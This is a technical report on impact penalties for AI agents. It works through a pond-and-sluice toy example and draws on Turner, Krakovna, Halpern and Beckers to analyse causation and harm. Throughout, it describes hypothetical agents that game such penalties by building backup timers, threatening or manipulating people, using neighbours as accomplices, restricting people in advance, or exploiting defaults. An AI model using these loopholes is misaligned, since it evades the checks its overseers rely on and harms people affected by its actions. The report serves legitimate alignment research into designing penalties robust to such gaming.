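A penalty could count only a share of the damage from a reaction. Turner had a hunch that a solution might use the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. But counting a share would only weaken both incentives. If the agent's penalty includes half of the 30 for the water that neighbours fetch, the agent still gains by padlocking the gate. If it includes a twentieth of the 100 for the pond, the agent still gains by tipping off the neighbour.

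Counting people's reactions as impact does lead to clinginess, but probably not the extreme kind Turner feared, in which the agent puts people in stasis. Vika replied in the comments that stasis is itself a large effect, and that the penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. Freezing people would indeed incur a large penalty, because they carry on with their lives in the comparison world. Keeping them from learning anything that would change their plans, as with the secret cure, would incur a much smaller one. A clingy agent may also manipulate people. Another commenter described an AI that foresees a drastic human response to its actions and talks people out of it to keep its measured impact low.

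Leaving people's reactions out of the penalty gives the agent an incentive to manipulate them only if it wants something they can be pushed into doing. Turner says an agent with good goals stays well behaved under his rule, but this is little reassurance because the penalty exists for agents with bad goals. He says such an agent could threaten people with something terrible if it can influence them only through the consequences they face, or coerce them more directly if it has a more direct way to influence them.

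Threats carry an especially small penalty under his final formula, which counts only effects that really happen. Suppose the agent tells the neighbour that it will flood his house unless he drains the pond. If the neighbour gives in, the flood never happens, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

### Can a rule recognize manipulation without judging it?

Turner put this premise as a question when he asked how to distinguish, without value judgments, a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from a machine that does something after which a person decides to break a vase "for some reason".

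*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) reviews the main philosophical accounts of manipulation and finds no widely accepted theory. One account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation, but it isn't clear what counts as bypassing it. Accounts based on trickery miss charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, while an account based on pressure misses some forms of trickery. Counting any behavior that fits at least one of several accounts would arguably include a lot that nobody would call manipulation. Everyday judgments don't offer a neutral test either, because whether people think someone was forced to act seems to depend partly on how they judge the act morally. Psychologists disagree about why.

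But a penalty doesn't need a complete theory of manipulation, and a few partial rules look fairly neutral. A threat makes refusing worse for a person than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A designer could define that from the person's own preferences, without deciding whether those preferences are good. A lie is an assertion that has a low probability under the agent's own model of the world. Rules against threats and lies would catch the gunpoint case and the threatened flood, but not the agent at the pond, which told the neighbour the truth.

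A designer could also measure influence without defining "manipulation". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments that tracked whether people's beliefs grew stronger or flipped after contact with an AI model, and whether the model got them to act. The comparison group received the information on static cards, and the belief results are odds ratios relative to that group. If 20 in 100 neighbours would pump the pond after reading a card and 80 in 100 would after talking to the agent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a ratio of 16. The ratio is the same whether the agent lied to them or gave them a good reason, so a penalty on it would punish a useful warning as much as a deception. The researchers also measured how often the model engaged in harmful behavior, but somebody has to decide which behaviors count as harmful.

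The tip at the pond is suspicious because the agent gave it so that the neighbour would drain the pond. People seem to care about such reasons. In three experiments by Wu, one agent helped or hindered another, sometimes only by signalling its intentions. The model that best fitted people's judgments of responsibility combined the agent's inferred intention with its causal role. An impact penalty that copied this model would need a reliable way to infer the agent's intentions.

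So the premise is too strong if it means that neutral rules can never catch coercion. It is more plausible for true statements that an agent picks for their effect, and a capable agent would have many of those to choose from.

### Does the penalty have to avoid value judgments?

Later in 2018 Turner listed neutrality about values among the properties an impact measure should have. Designers want an impact penalty in case they fail to teach the agent what people value, and a penalty that depends on the same teaching is likely to fail too. Turner no longer endorses using the list to grade measures, but this argument is sound. It doesn't show that every value judgment is equally risky, though. A rule about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable is much narrower than a full account of human values, and a designer could test it separately.

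According to an AI alignment newsletter, both failures happen because the agent doesn't know what people want. On this view, an agent becomes clingy when it overestimates how many side effects people object to, and manipulates people when it underestimates this.

Turner came to think that the trade-off arises when a penalty is defined by particular effects in the world. His later measure, attainable utility preservation, is defined by the agent's abilities instead. Under this measure, whether neighbours fetch water affects the agent's penalty only if it changes what the agent could achieve. The agent can therefore send a neighbour to drain the pond without penalty if none of its auxiliary goals involves water.

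### Krakovna's alternative trade-off

Vika suggested in her comment that, at least for penalties that also count reversible effects, the real conflict might instead be between avoiding offsetting and avoiding manipulation. The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but can encourage manipulation, because people's reactions become part of the baseline once they are under way. The inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting. She wondered whether some combination of the two baselines would avoid both problems.

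We can test this on the pond and the vase on the conveyor belt (the arithmetic is original to this report). If the agent tells the neighbour and then pumps, it gets no penalty under a stepwise baseline that exempts his reaction, and a penalty of 100 under the inaction baseline. In the vase example, as before, the reward for the rescue is 50, and the inaction penalty is 38 if the vase stays off the belt or 2 if the agent soon puts it back. Suppose the stepwise penalty is 10 each time the agent moves the vase.

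| Charge | Tells neighbour, then pumps | Rescues vase, leaves it safe | Rescues vase, puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, reactions exempt | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction from the start | 100 | 38 | 2 |
| Both added together | 100 | 48 | 22 |
| The smaller of the two at each step | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the charges together protects the pond, but the agent puts the vase back, because that leaves it with 28 instead of 2. Raising the stepwise charge doesn't help. Leaving the vase in safety would be better for the agent than putting it back only if that charge exceeded 36. The penalty for the rescue would then exceed 74, for a reward of 50, so the agent would leave the vase on the belt to break. Applying only the smaller charge removes the reason to put the vase back, but it lets the agent use the neighbour without penalty.

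A more selective combination would apply the inaction baseline only to effects that pass through other people's choices, and the stepwise baseline to everything else. The pond would again incur a penalty of 100, and the agent could leave the vase alone once it was safe. But the agent would be penalized for every reaction to its work, including the neighbours' use of the new path, so it would padlock the gate. This design avoids Vika's trade-off but has Turner's.

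### Forecasting how people will react

The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts comes closest to the combination Vika wanted, provided the rollouts include people's reactions. When the agent speaks to the neighbour, the rollout includes him draining the pond, so the agent receives a penalty of 100 at step 1. Afterwards his plan is part of the baseline, and the agent gains nothing by stopping him. In a later exchange with Turner, Vika argued that this design leads an agent to prefer actions that cause people to change fewer things in response. She considered this desirable because the same property keeps an agent from scapegoating.

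Turner agreed that it would be a good property in the hands of a reasonable person, but he worried that the agent would restrict people in advance as much as it could. In the path example, the agent scores −20 if it clears the path with the gate open, because the rollout includes the water that neighbours will fetch. If it padlocks the gate at step 1 and clears the path at step 2, it scores 9, as it did under the inaction baseline.

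The forecast also has to be right about people, who are harder to predict than a sluice. Let $q$ be the probability, according to the penalty's model, that the neighbour will drain the pond once he hears about the water. The agent's penalty for telling him is $100q$. If he then gets out his pump and the model's probability that he will drain the pond rises to 1, the agent can empty it at step 2 with no further penalty, for a score of $10-100q$. If the model is accurate, the plan loses on average unless $q$ is below 0.1, in which case the neighbour usually ignores the tip. But an agent that predicts him better than the model does can tell him only when $q$ is 0.05 and he is in fact sure to act, and it scores 5 each time.

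## Charging the act that actually caused the harm

A penalty on differences between two worlds fails when a backup makes them alike. A designer can instead penalize the agent for what its acts actually caused. At the pond, the agent's pump took the water, and the sluice later opened on an empty pond. To capture this, the designer can describe effects so finely that the pump emptying the pond and the sluice emptying it count as different events, or use a formal definition of an actual cause.

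### Matching effects in time, manner and object

Under Turner's asteroid rule, a backup exempts the agent from the penalty only if it would have had the same effect on the same object, at the same time and in the same manner. A sluice that opens one step after the pumping doesn't meet this condition, so the agent receives the full penalty of 100.

Philosophers have tried something similar. David Lewis, who analyzed causation in terms of counterfactuals, concedes in *Causation As Influence* (2000) that the simplest version of his analysis fails in cases like that of the two stone-throwers. Describing the effect in finer detail can restore the dependence. Lewis calls an event "fragile" if any change in its details would make it a different event (Goh 2020). If the first boy had not thrown his stone, the window would have broken half a second later and probably into different pieces, so if the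 breaking is fragile, it did depend on his throw.

The drawback is that every change of timing counts as impact. An agent that pumps out water that a storm would have washed away at step 3 gets a penalty of 100, although nobody is worse off. Or suppose the agent piles sandbags against the bank, and the storm breaches it an hour later than it otherwise would have. The later breach occurs only if the agent acts, so the agent is penalized for it and gets no credit for preventing the earlier one. If the sandbags have a 60 percent chance of holding, the agent's expected penalty is 40 for trying and zero for doing nothing.

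A designer could treat two events as the same if they happen within an hour of each other. The agent would then set the sluice to open less than an hour after it pumps.

Even with no tolerance, the later act incurs no penalty if the backup is precise enough. The agent can put a second pump of the same make on a timer, so that it would draw the same water through the same hose on the same step. Pumping by hand then changes nothing about the time, manner or object of the harm.

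Turner's full formula still penalizes this agent, but at the setup step. The formula compares runs in which the agent stops acting one step apart, and it counts only effects that really happen. If the pond would have stayed full without the agent, its emptying has to enter the runs at some step, and the agent is penalized at that step. With the sluice as the backup, that step is when the agent pumps, since the sluice's version of the emptying never occurs. With a perfectly matched second pump, it is when the agent sets the timer. To escape the penalty, the agent needs both a perfect match and a delay that outlasts the runs, which is impossible in Turner's idealized setting because the runs never end.

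Lewis's own solution was to replace simple dependence with influence. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, describes influence as a pattern of dependences between "alterations" of two events, which are versions of each event with an exact time and manner. If the agent had pumped a minute earlier, the pond would have emptied a minute earlier. If it had set the timer for a minute later, the outcome would have been the same, because there was no water left to drain. Pumping therefore influences the outcome and the timer does not, even when the backup is a perfectly matched second pump.

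Jovanovic's counterexamples follow a pattern from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined a bystander ready to bring about the same result if a person showed signs of choosing otherwise. An agent could build a controller that plays this role, using a valve and a second pump to keep the water level on a fixed schedule however the agent ran its own pump. Changing the agent's pumping would then not change how the water emptied, so influence would fail in the same way as simple dependence.

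### A causal model of the pond

A test for actual causation removes the act while keeping some other facts as they really were, and it doesn't need a fine description of the outcome. Stephen Yablo, in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, describes causation as requiring "dependence with the right things held fixed", but it is hard to say which things are the right ones.

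Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a precise rule. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that show how each variable depends on the others. An event, or a set of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- If the event had been different, and some other variables had kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened.
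- No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

Any of the variables can be held fixed, or none. If none are, the second condition is the ordinary "but for" test.

The pond needs four variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. (This model is original working, not a published result.) Let $S$ be whether the agent sets the timer, $P$ whether it pumps, $O$ whether the sluice empties the pond, and $E$ whether the pond ends up empty. Then

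$$O = S \wedge \neg P, \qquad E = P \vee O$$

The sluice empties the pond if the agent set the timer and did not pump first. The pond ends up empty if either the pump or the sluice empties it.

Suppose the agent sets the timer and then pumps, so that $S=1$, $P=1$, $O=0$ and $E=1$. If we remove the pumping and let everything else follow from the equations, $O$ becomes 1 and the pond is still empty. But if we remove the pumping and hold $O$ at its actual value of 0, the pond stays full, so pumping is an actual cause. The timer is not a cause, because the agent still pumps without it and $E$ stays at 1 whatever we hold fixed. If the agent sets the timer and never pumps, removing the timer leaves the pond full, so the timer is the cause.

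Halpern treats the two stone-throwers in the same way, with a variable for whether the second stone hits the window. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed changes to the facts, such as supposing that the second boy never threw, and needed a further condition to avoid blaming the second boy. Halpern allows only actual values because people who blame the first boy point out that his stone actually hit the window and the other didn't.

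### Which step pays

A penalty based on this definition charges the timer plan 100, so the agent scores −90, the same as for pumping openly. Full rollouts give the same total but penalize the agent for setting the timer instead of for pumping.

| What the agent does | Full rollouts | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps without a timer | 100 for pumping | 100 for pumping |
| Sets the timer, then pumps | 100 for the timer | 100 for pumping |
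| Sets the timer and lets the sluice open | 100 for the timer | 100 for the timer |
| Sets the timer, then cancels it | 100 for the timer | 0 |

The last row matters when the agent has a good reason to build the backup. In the earlier example, the operator pays 150 for a test of the timer. Rollouts that give no refund lead the agent to pump the pond dry when it should cancel. Under actual causation, the agent scores 150 if it cancels, 60 if it pumps and 50 if it lets the sluice open, so it cancels.

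But the designer can't assign the penalty until the outcome is known, because when the agent sets the timer, nobody can yet tell whether the timer or the pump will cause the harm. A learning agent therefore receives the penalty long after the act, which makes learning harder. If the sluice opens after the final evaluation, the penalty misses the harm unless it includes a forecast.

The designer also has to charge each harm only once. If the pump works only after the agent has opened a valve, opening the valve and starting the pump are both causes of the empty pond, and charging for each would double the penalty.

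### Backups that the agent did not build

Holding the backup at its actual value works no matter who supplied the backup. This solves a problem with the inaction baseline, which penalizes the agent less if its operator would probably have used another system instead. Under actual causation, we hold that other system at 0 because it did not pump the pond, so the agent gets the full penalty of 100. Similarly, if two AIs would each take over from the other, this no longer reduces either one's penalty. A cancer drug that kills the patient on the day the cancer would have is also an actual cause of the death, although the outcome is almost the same as under the inaction baseline.

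But the agent is also penalized 100 for using water that a storm was about to wash away. The equations are the same whether the agent or the weather set $S$ to 1, so the definition doesn't distinguish a backup the agent built from one it found. If the storm is certain, the penalty only causes the water to be wasted.

The penalty also counts effects that pass through other agents. If the agent builds a robot that pumps the pond, the agent is penalized when the robot pumps, because the pond would have stayed full if the agent hadn't built the robot. The same applies if the agent tells the neighbour about the unguarded water. Counting these effects removes the incentive for scapegoating, but it makes the agent responsible for whatever people do after hearing from it, which brings back clinginess.

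### When pumping is only part of a cause

The argument about the pond relied on the variable $O$. Suppose the designer's model omits $O$ and the pond ends up empty if the agent sets the timer or pumps, so that $E = P \vee S$. Removing the pumping still leaves the pond empty, and holding other variables fixed can't change that. The pond stays full only if both acts are removed. By the third condition, the timer and the pumping are a cause together, and each is only part of a cause. A penalty that applied only when a single act was a complete cause would therefore be zero.

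The same happens in the full model if the agent arranges for both causes to act at once. If the sluice opens while the pump is running, and either would have emptied the pond, then $O$ is actually 1, and with $O$ held there the pond would still empty without the pump. Halpern gives the example of two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If 80 are enough, only the larger polluter is a cause. If 50 are enough, neither company alone is a cause, but the two together are.

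So the penalty has to apply to parts of causes, which closes the loophole for any backup that the agent built. Suppose the harm would not have occurred if the agent had done nothing. Then replacing all the agent's acts with no-ops, and holding nothing else fixed, removes the harm. Among those acts there must be a smallest group that passes the second condition, and this group is an actual cause. At least one of the agent's acts is therefore a cause or part of one. This argument, which is also original working, holds in any model that includes the agent's acts and correctly predicts what would follow from inaction, whether or not the model has a variable for the sluice.

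Splitting the charge among the parts of a cause would undo this. If the agent sets ten timers and then pumps, these eleven acts are parts of one cause in a model without $O$. Each act's equal share of the damage of 100 is about 9.1, less than the 10 the agent earns for pumping. The penalty has to add up the shares of all the agent's own acts, which brings the total back to 100.

### Who supplies the model

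Adding variables to the model can also change which events count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to burn down a forest. In the simplest model, each is only part of a cause. If we add variables for whether the match alone, the lightning alone or both together started the fire, the match and the lightning each become a cause on their own. If we add only the variable for the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of one. Halpern considers this a strength, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about.

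Whoever draws up the causal model can decide whom an impact penalty applies to. Suppose the storm would empty the pond at the same moment as the pump. A designer who adds a variable for "the pump alone emptied it" and no others makes the storm the only cause, so the pumping is not penalized. An engineered backup is less sensitive to the choice of variables, because the agent is responsible for both the timer and the pumping and is penalized whichever one the model identifies as the cause.

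A model that omits the timer still gives the right result, because pumping is then the only thing that empties the pond. The risky model includes the timer but has no record of what the timer actually did. A system that learns its causal model from data could easily learn the risky one, because it would see that timers empty ponds without ever seeing a sluice open on a dry pond.

The calculation can also be slow. Deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With 20 variables that could be held fixed, there are about a million combinations to check. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) expect that this will rarely matter in practice, because the models will be small or have symmetries that simplify the work. That is plausible for a dispute about one accident, but less so for a penalty that has to assess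 every act of an agent in a large environment.

### Harm below a default level

The definition of actual cause does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a measure of a person's welfare and a default level for it. An act harms someone if it leaves the person below the default and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

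They test the definition on preemption, where one event brings about an outcome before another can. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died either way, so simply comparing what happens with and without the heart attack shows no harm. The model includes a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, which is 0 because he is already dead. If that variable is held at 0 and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so under the definition the heart attack harmed him. They see the same structure in the case of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

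In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm. If $u(o)$ is the person's welfare in the actual outcome, $u(o')$ is their welfare in the better alternative and $d$ is the default, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

Suppose the pond belongs to a farmer whose welfare is 100 when it is full and 0 when it is empty. With a default of 100, the agent's pumping harms her by 100, whether or not there is a timer. If the designer sets the default at 5, because ponds in the area are usually almost dry by then, the harm is only 5 and the agent gains by pumping openly.

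The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is no worse off than the default, so Batman has not harmed him. If Batman doesn't tip a waiter, whether he has harmed the waiter depends on whether waiters in that country normally get tips. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. But to use the default in an impact penalty, designers would have to judge what people are entitled to, which they had hoped to avoid.

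Another difficulty arises when an act prevents something worse. In one example, an autonomous car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, but much less badly than hitting a stationary car would have. If we hold fixed that no collision happened, the driver would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve counts as harming him. Beckers and colleagues therefore define "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The car did no strict harm compared with staying on course.

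The designer of an impact penalty faces a similar choice. Suppose a bank is about to burst and do 100 units of damage, and the agent can prevent this by digging a relief channel that ruins a garden, which does 30 units of damage. A penalty on harm is 30 for digging and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent lets the bank burst. A penalty on strict harm lets the agent dig.

But under strict harm, the agent can escape the penalty again. It can rig the sluice so that it would drain the pond and also flood the path, for a total damage of 101. Pumping the pond dry now prevents something slightly worse, so it is not a strict harm. The timer is not a cause of the empty pond either, because the pump emptied it. The agent is penalized for neither act and keeps its 10. It therefore does better with a backup that would do more damage than the pump than with one that would do the same damage.

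*Counterfactual harm* instead lets the analyst choose which causal paths count. In one of its examples, a thief steals one dollar from a man just before another thief would have stolen two. In another, a woman painlessly shoots a captive just before his captor would have tortured him to death. Both cases have the same equations, but people tend to say that the thief did harm and the woman did not. The paper therefore ignores the effect on the second wrongdoer in the theft and includes it in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeler tailor the result. For an impact penalty, someone would also have to choose the paths in advance, for acts that nobody has thought of yet.

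### Harms that the agent could not have averted

If we hold facts fixed, we can blame an agent for something it could not have prevented. In an example from *Counterfactual harm*, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. A sniper then shoots and kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, that sniper would have held fire, but another would have killed the soldier. Yet if we hold fixed that the other sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer harmed him under Beckers and colleagues' definition.

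A penalty on this basis would also distort the officer's choice. If he attempts the rescue and the other sniper shoots the soldier, the attempt is not a cause of the death, because without it the soldier would have drowned. The officer would therefore be penalized for staying on the bank but not for attempting the rescue, even though the soldier dies either way.

Part of the problem is that the definition compares an act with every available alternative. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so both leave 80 percent alive. *Counterfactual harm* compares each treatment with no treatment and finds that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 percent, since half of those it kills would have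 died anyway. Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 16 percent for treatment 1, because treatment 2 would have saved some of the patients who die, and at 20 percent for treatment 2, because they count everyone it kills.

An impact penalty can use actual causation while comparing each act only with the no-op. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, because it never interferes with the disease, and treatment 2 harms 20 percent of patients. An agent that does nothing is never penalized, so neither the officer on the bank nor an agent that lets a farmer drain her own pond is penalized. Beckers and colleagues reject such a default for medicine, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. For an impact penalty this result is intended, though it depends on which default policy the designer chooses.

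Comparing only with the no-op doesn't remove every false charge. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. But in a model with a variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train did not take the left-hand track. Without the flip, it would then not have arrived, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. By the same reasoning, an agent that turns a gate and sends floodwater down one ditch instead of another is charged for flooding a field that both ditches lead to.

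Halpern's remedy excludes scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a switch set to the left with no train on the left-hand track. Halpern (2008) had already concluded, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, that equations alone do not determine what caused what and that a theory of defaults is also needed. But the case against the pump relies on a similar scenario, in which the agent sets the timer and leaves the water alone, and the sluice somehow fails to drain it. A designer who excludes the railway scenario as abnormal needs a reason to keep the pond scenario.

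One possible reason is that pumping would have emptied the pond even without the timer, while turning the gate would have flooded nothing without the flood. A penalty could apply only to acts that would be enough to do the harm without the backup. The designer would then have to specify which processes the test removes, and an agent could defeat the test by building a pump that works only while the sluice timer is running.

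## Deciding whether a backup counts as the agent's own doing

Under actual causation, the agent gets a penalty of 100 for pumping whether the backup is its own timer or a storm that nobody could have stopped. A designer who wants to penalize the agent only when the backup is its timer can go back to comparing the world with what would otherwise have happened, leaving out any backups the agent made. But it is hard to decide which backups count as the agent's.

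### Removing all the agent's acts together

Removing the agent's acts one at a time shows no harm at the pond, but removing them together does.

| Acts removed | Damage that remains | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The timer only | 100 | 0 |
| The pumping only | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 100 |

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the same pattern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so neither act by itself makes him worse off. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. This excludes a passer-by whose conduct made no difference. The pond is a simpler case, because one agent performs both acts and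 nobody has to divide the blame.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. A penalty measured against it penalizes the agent for the timer plan but not for the storm. However, it also lets an agent rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt to break.

One can fix this by also removing only the later acts. (This is original working, not a published result.) With $W(t)$ again standing for the final damage if the agent stops acting after step $t$, the agent pays, after the last step $T$,

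$$W(T) - \min_{0 \le t \le T} W(t)$$

which is the gap between the actual damage and the least damage that would have followed if the agent had stopped at some earlier point. The table assumes that a broken vase counts as 10.

| What the agent does | $W(0)$, $W(1)$, $W(2)$ | Charge under the inaction baseline | Charge under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the timer, then pumps | 0, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 |
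| Sets the timer, then cancels it | 0, 100, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, then pumps ahead of a storm | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back | 10, 0, 10 | 0 | 10 |

A drawback of the formula is that it also penalizes the agent for withdrawing help. Suppose the agent piles up sandbags that would hold back the storm, then removes them because it needs them elsewhere. The pond ends up as empty as if the agent had never come, but the agent receives a penalty of 100. It therefore has a reason not to start helping unless it can finish.

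The designer also has to decide whether to apply the formula to total damage or to each thing separately. If the formula applies to total damage, an agent can pump the pond dry and cancel the penalty by saving a barn worth 100 from a fire. If it applies to each thing separately, the agent gets a penalty of 100 for the pond, but also one of 30 for a garden it ruins to stop a bank from bursting.

### Dividing the charge with the Shapley value

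Turner's hunch about the Shapley value suggests a different rule, under which the agent is penalized only for its share of a harm that several things could have caused. Each contributor's share is the change in damage when it joins the contributors before it, averaged equally over every order in which they could join one at a time.

Suppose the agent's pump and $n$ backups could each empty the pond alone. Whichever joins first raises the damage from 0 to 100, and the rest change nothing. The pump comes first in one order out of every $n+1$, so the agent pays

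$$\frac{100}{n+1}$$

(This and the other calculations with shares are original to this report.) With one timer the agent is charged 50, which is more than the 10 it earns. With ten timers it is charged about 9.1, which is less than it earns, so it gains overall if it loses nothing by setting the timers. Dividing the charge equally among the parts of an actual cause gave the same figure, but there the designer could add up the shares of the agent's own acts. Here the other ten shares belong to the timers, and no one is charged for them.

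Adding a penalty for each timer makes the trick harder. If each timer adds $c$, the total penalty for $n$ timers is $cn + 100/(n+1)$. When $c$ is 1, the total never falls below 19, so the agent leaves the pond alone. The trick is worthwhile only if $c$ is below about 0.26, and then the agent needs about 19 timers. The penalty may well be that small for an agent that can start twenty timers with a line of code.

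The storm also counts as a contributor, so an agent receives a penalty of 50 if it pumps just before the storm, and it will let the water go to waste instead. The rule therefore penalizes the agent too much for using a backup it found and too little for building many of its own.

The agent's penalty is no longer too low if the model represents the timers as existing only because of the agent. Any group of contributors then causes 100 damage if it includes the agent and none otherwise. The damage appears when the agent joins, whatever the order, so the agent's share is the full 100 and the timers' shares are zero. But the designer can build this model only after deciding that the timers are the agent's doing.

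Splitting the penalty also lets the agent reduce its share by involving other people. If the agent tells one neighbor about the water and he pumps it, both were needed, so the agent's share is 50. If emptying the pond takes ten neighbors, each opening a different valve, all eleven parties were needed and the agent's share is 9.1. But if any one of the ten could do the whole job, the agent's share is 90.9, because its tip was essential and no single neighbor was. An agent that gets reward for the pumped water would therefore prefer schemes that need many accomplices.

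### A default fixed outside the agent's control

A designer can avoid classifying backups by choosing the comparison in advance and putting it out of the agent's reach. The definition in *Counterfactual harm* has this form. It takes as inputs a causal model, a measure of the person's welfare, and a default action or policy. If the agent took action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

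$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed from it, and $U$ is the person's welfare. The formula computes what the default would have led to, given what actually happened, and counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

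The welfare of the farmer from the previous section falls from 100 to 0 when her pond runs dry. If the default is to leave the pump off at step 2, the harm is 0, because the sluice would have drained the pond. If the default is a policy of never setting a timer and never pumping, the harm is 100. When the backup is the storm instead of the sluice, the harm is still 0 under that policy, because the storm would have emptied the pond anyway.

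So the default has to cover the agent's whole history. The version that *Counterfactual harm* gives for a series of decisions instead applies the default from the agent's current state at each step, and at step 2 that state includes the timer. This version is meant for an AI system that chooses a patient's treatment over many visits, where the patient's present condition is a natural starting point for each choice. But if the system had earlier prescribed something that made the standard treatment dangerous, it could then give an equally dangerous treatment without doing any harm by this measure.

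The analyst can also block some causal paths, as in the example of the two thieves. Blocking the path from the pump to the sluice keeps the sluice shut in the comparison, so the harm is 100.

The paper suggests leaving out paths that run through other agents' actions when judging how harmful an act is in itself. That would block a neighbor or a pumping robot as a backup and let the storm count, as the designer wants. But a timer is not an agent, so its path would stay open, and an agent under this rule would choose a timer over a robot. The designer could also block paths through any device the agent built, but would then again have to decide which devices those are.

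### Who chooses the default, and how it ages

*Counterfactual harm* lets whoever applies its definition of harm choose the default. If a doctor fails to give the treatment that the guidelines require, the natural default is that treatment, and a patient who dies has been harmed. If a passer-by with no duty to the patient fails to give the treatment, the default is no treatment, and he has done no harm. Professional rules don't always determine the default. When a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug, the paper uses no treatment as the default, because the question is whether the drug was harmful.

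Whoever designs an impact penalty has to make this choice before the agent acts, often for situations nobody has foreseen. A fixed default is at least harder to manipulate than one that depends partly on the agent's actions.

Defaults also go out of date. Suppose the default is to follow the routine of the pond's former caretaker, who opened the sluice every Monday. If people later build houses downstream, an agent that opens the sluice on Monday and floods them incurs no penalty, because the default would flood them too. A default that responds to circumstances, such as whatever a careful caretaker would do now, stays suitable for longer, but somebody has to predict what that caretaker would do.

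Updating the default from recent practice can reopen the loophole. Suppose the pond refills every month, and pumping it dry earns 10 and does 100 damage each time. With a fixed default of not pumping, the agent loses 90 every month that it pumps. If the default copies the previous month's practice, the agent loses 90 in the first month and gains 10 every month after that, so it has a net gain from the eleventh month.

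Estimating the default from data carries a similar risk. When nobody knows the full causal model, the paper proposes charging an upper limit on the harm, which one can calculate from how often each outcome follows each action. For two actions and two outcomes, the probability that the agent emptied a pond that would otherwise have stayed full is at most

$$\min\{P(\text{full if the agent is idle}),\; P(\text{empty if the agent works})\}$$

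If the pond stays full in 90 percent of idle years and ends up empty in 30 percent of working years, the limit is 30 percent. But if the agent's timers were running during the idle years in the designer's data, the pond would have emptied in those years too. The measured probability that it stays full in an idle year would then be close to zero, and so would the penalty.

### Taking away the reason to build a backup

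In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's incentive instead of penalizing it for the result. They focus on what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. One example is the preferences of a content recommendation system's users. The system can score well by making its users more predictable, and nobody wants to specify which preferences users ought to have.

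Their method trains the agent on a modified score. For each action $a$, the score is the reward that would follow if the delicate state $Z$ took the values that it would have had under a default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow later. Changing the delicate state can't raise this score, so the agent has no reason to change it as a means to something else.

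In the pond example, the designer could make the timer the delicate state. The designer would then calculate the agent's score for setting the timer at step 1 as if the timer were off. Pumping at step 2 still carries a penalty of 100 in that calculation, so setting the timer only lowers the agent's score by 1, and the agent has no reason to do it.

The protection applies only to backups that the agent would build to escape the penalty. If the operator offers a reward of 150 for testing the timer, the agent sets it for that reason. The calculation at step 2 then starts from a world in which the timer is running, so pumping again carries no penalty. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. Their approach is safe only if the state is also "stable", meaning unlikely to come to harm unless somebody tries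 to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. A pond with a crumbling bank is not stable, because an agent could accidentally weaken the bank while clearing the path and then pump the water out without penalty.

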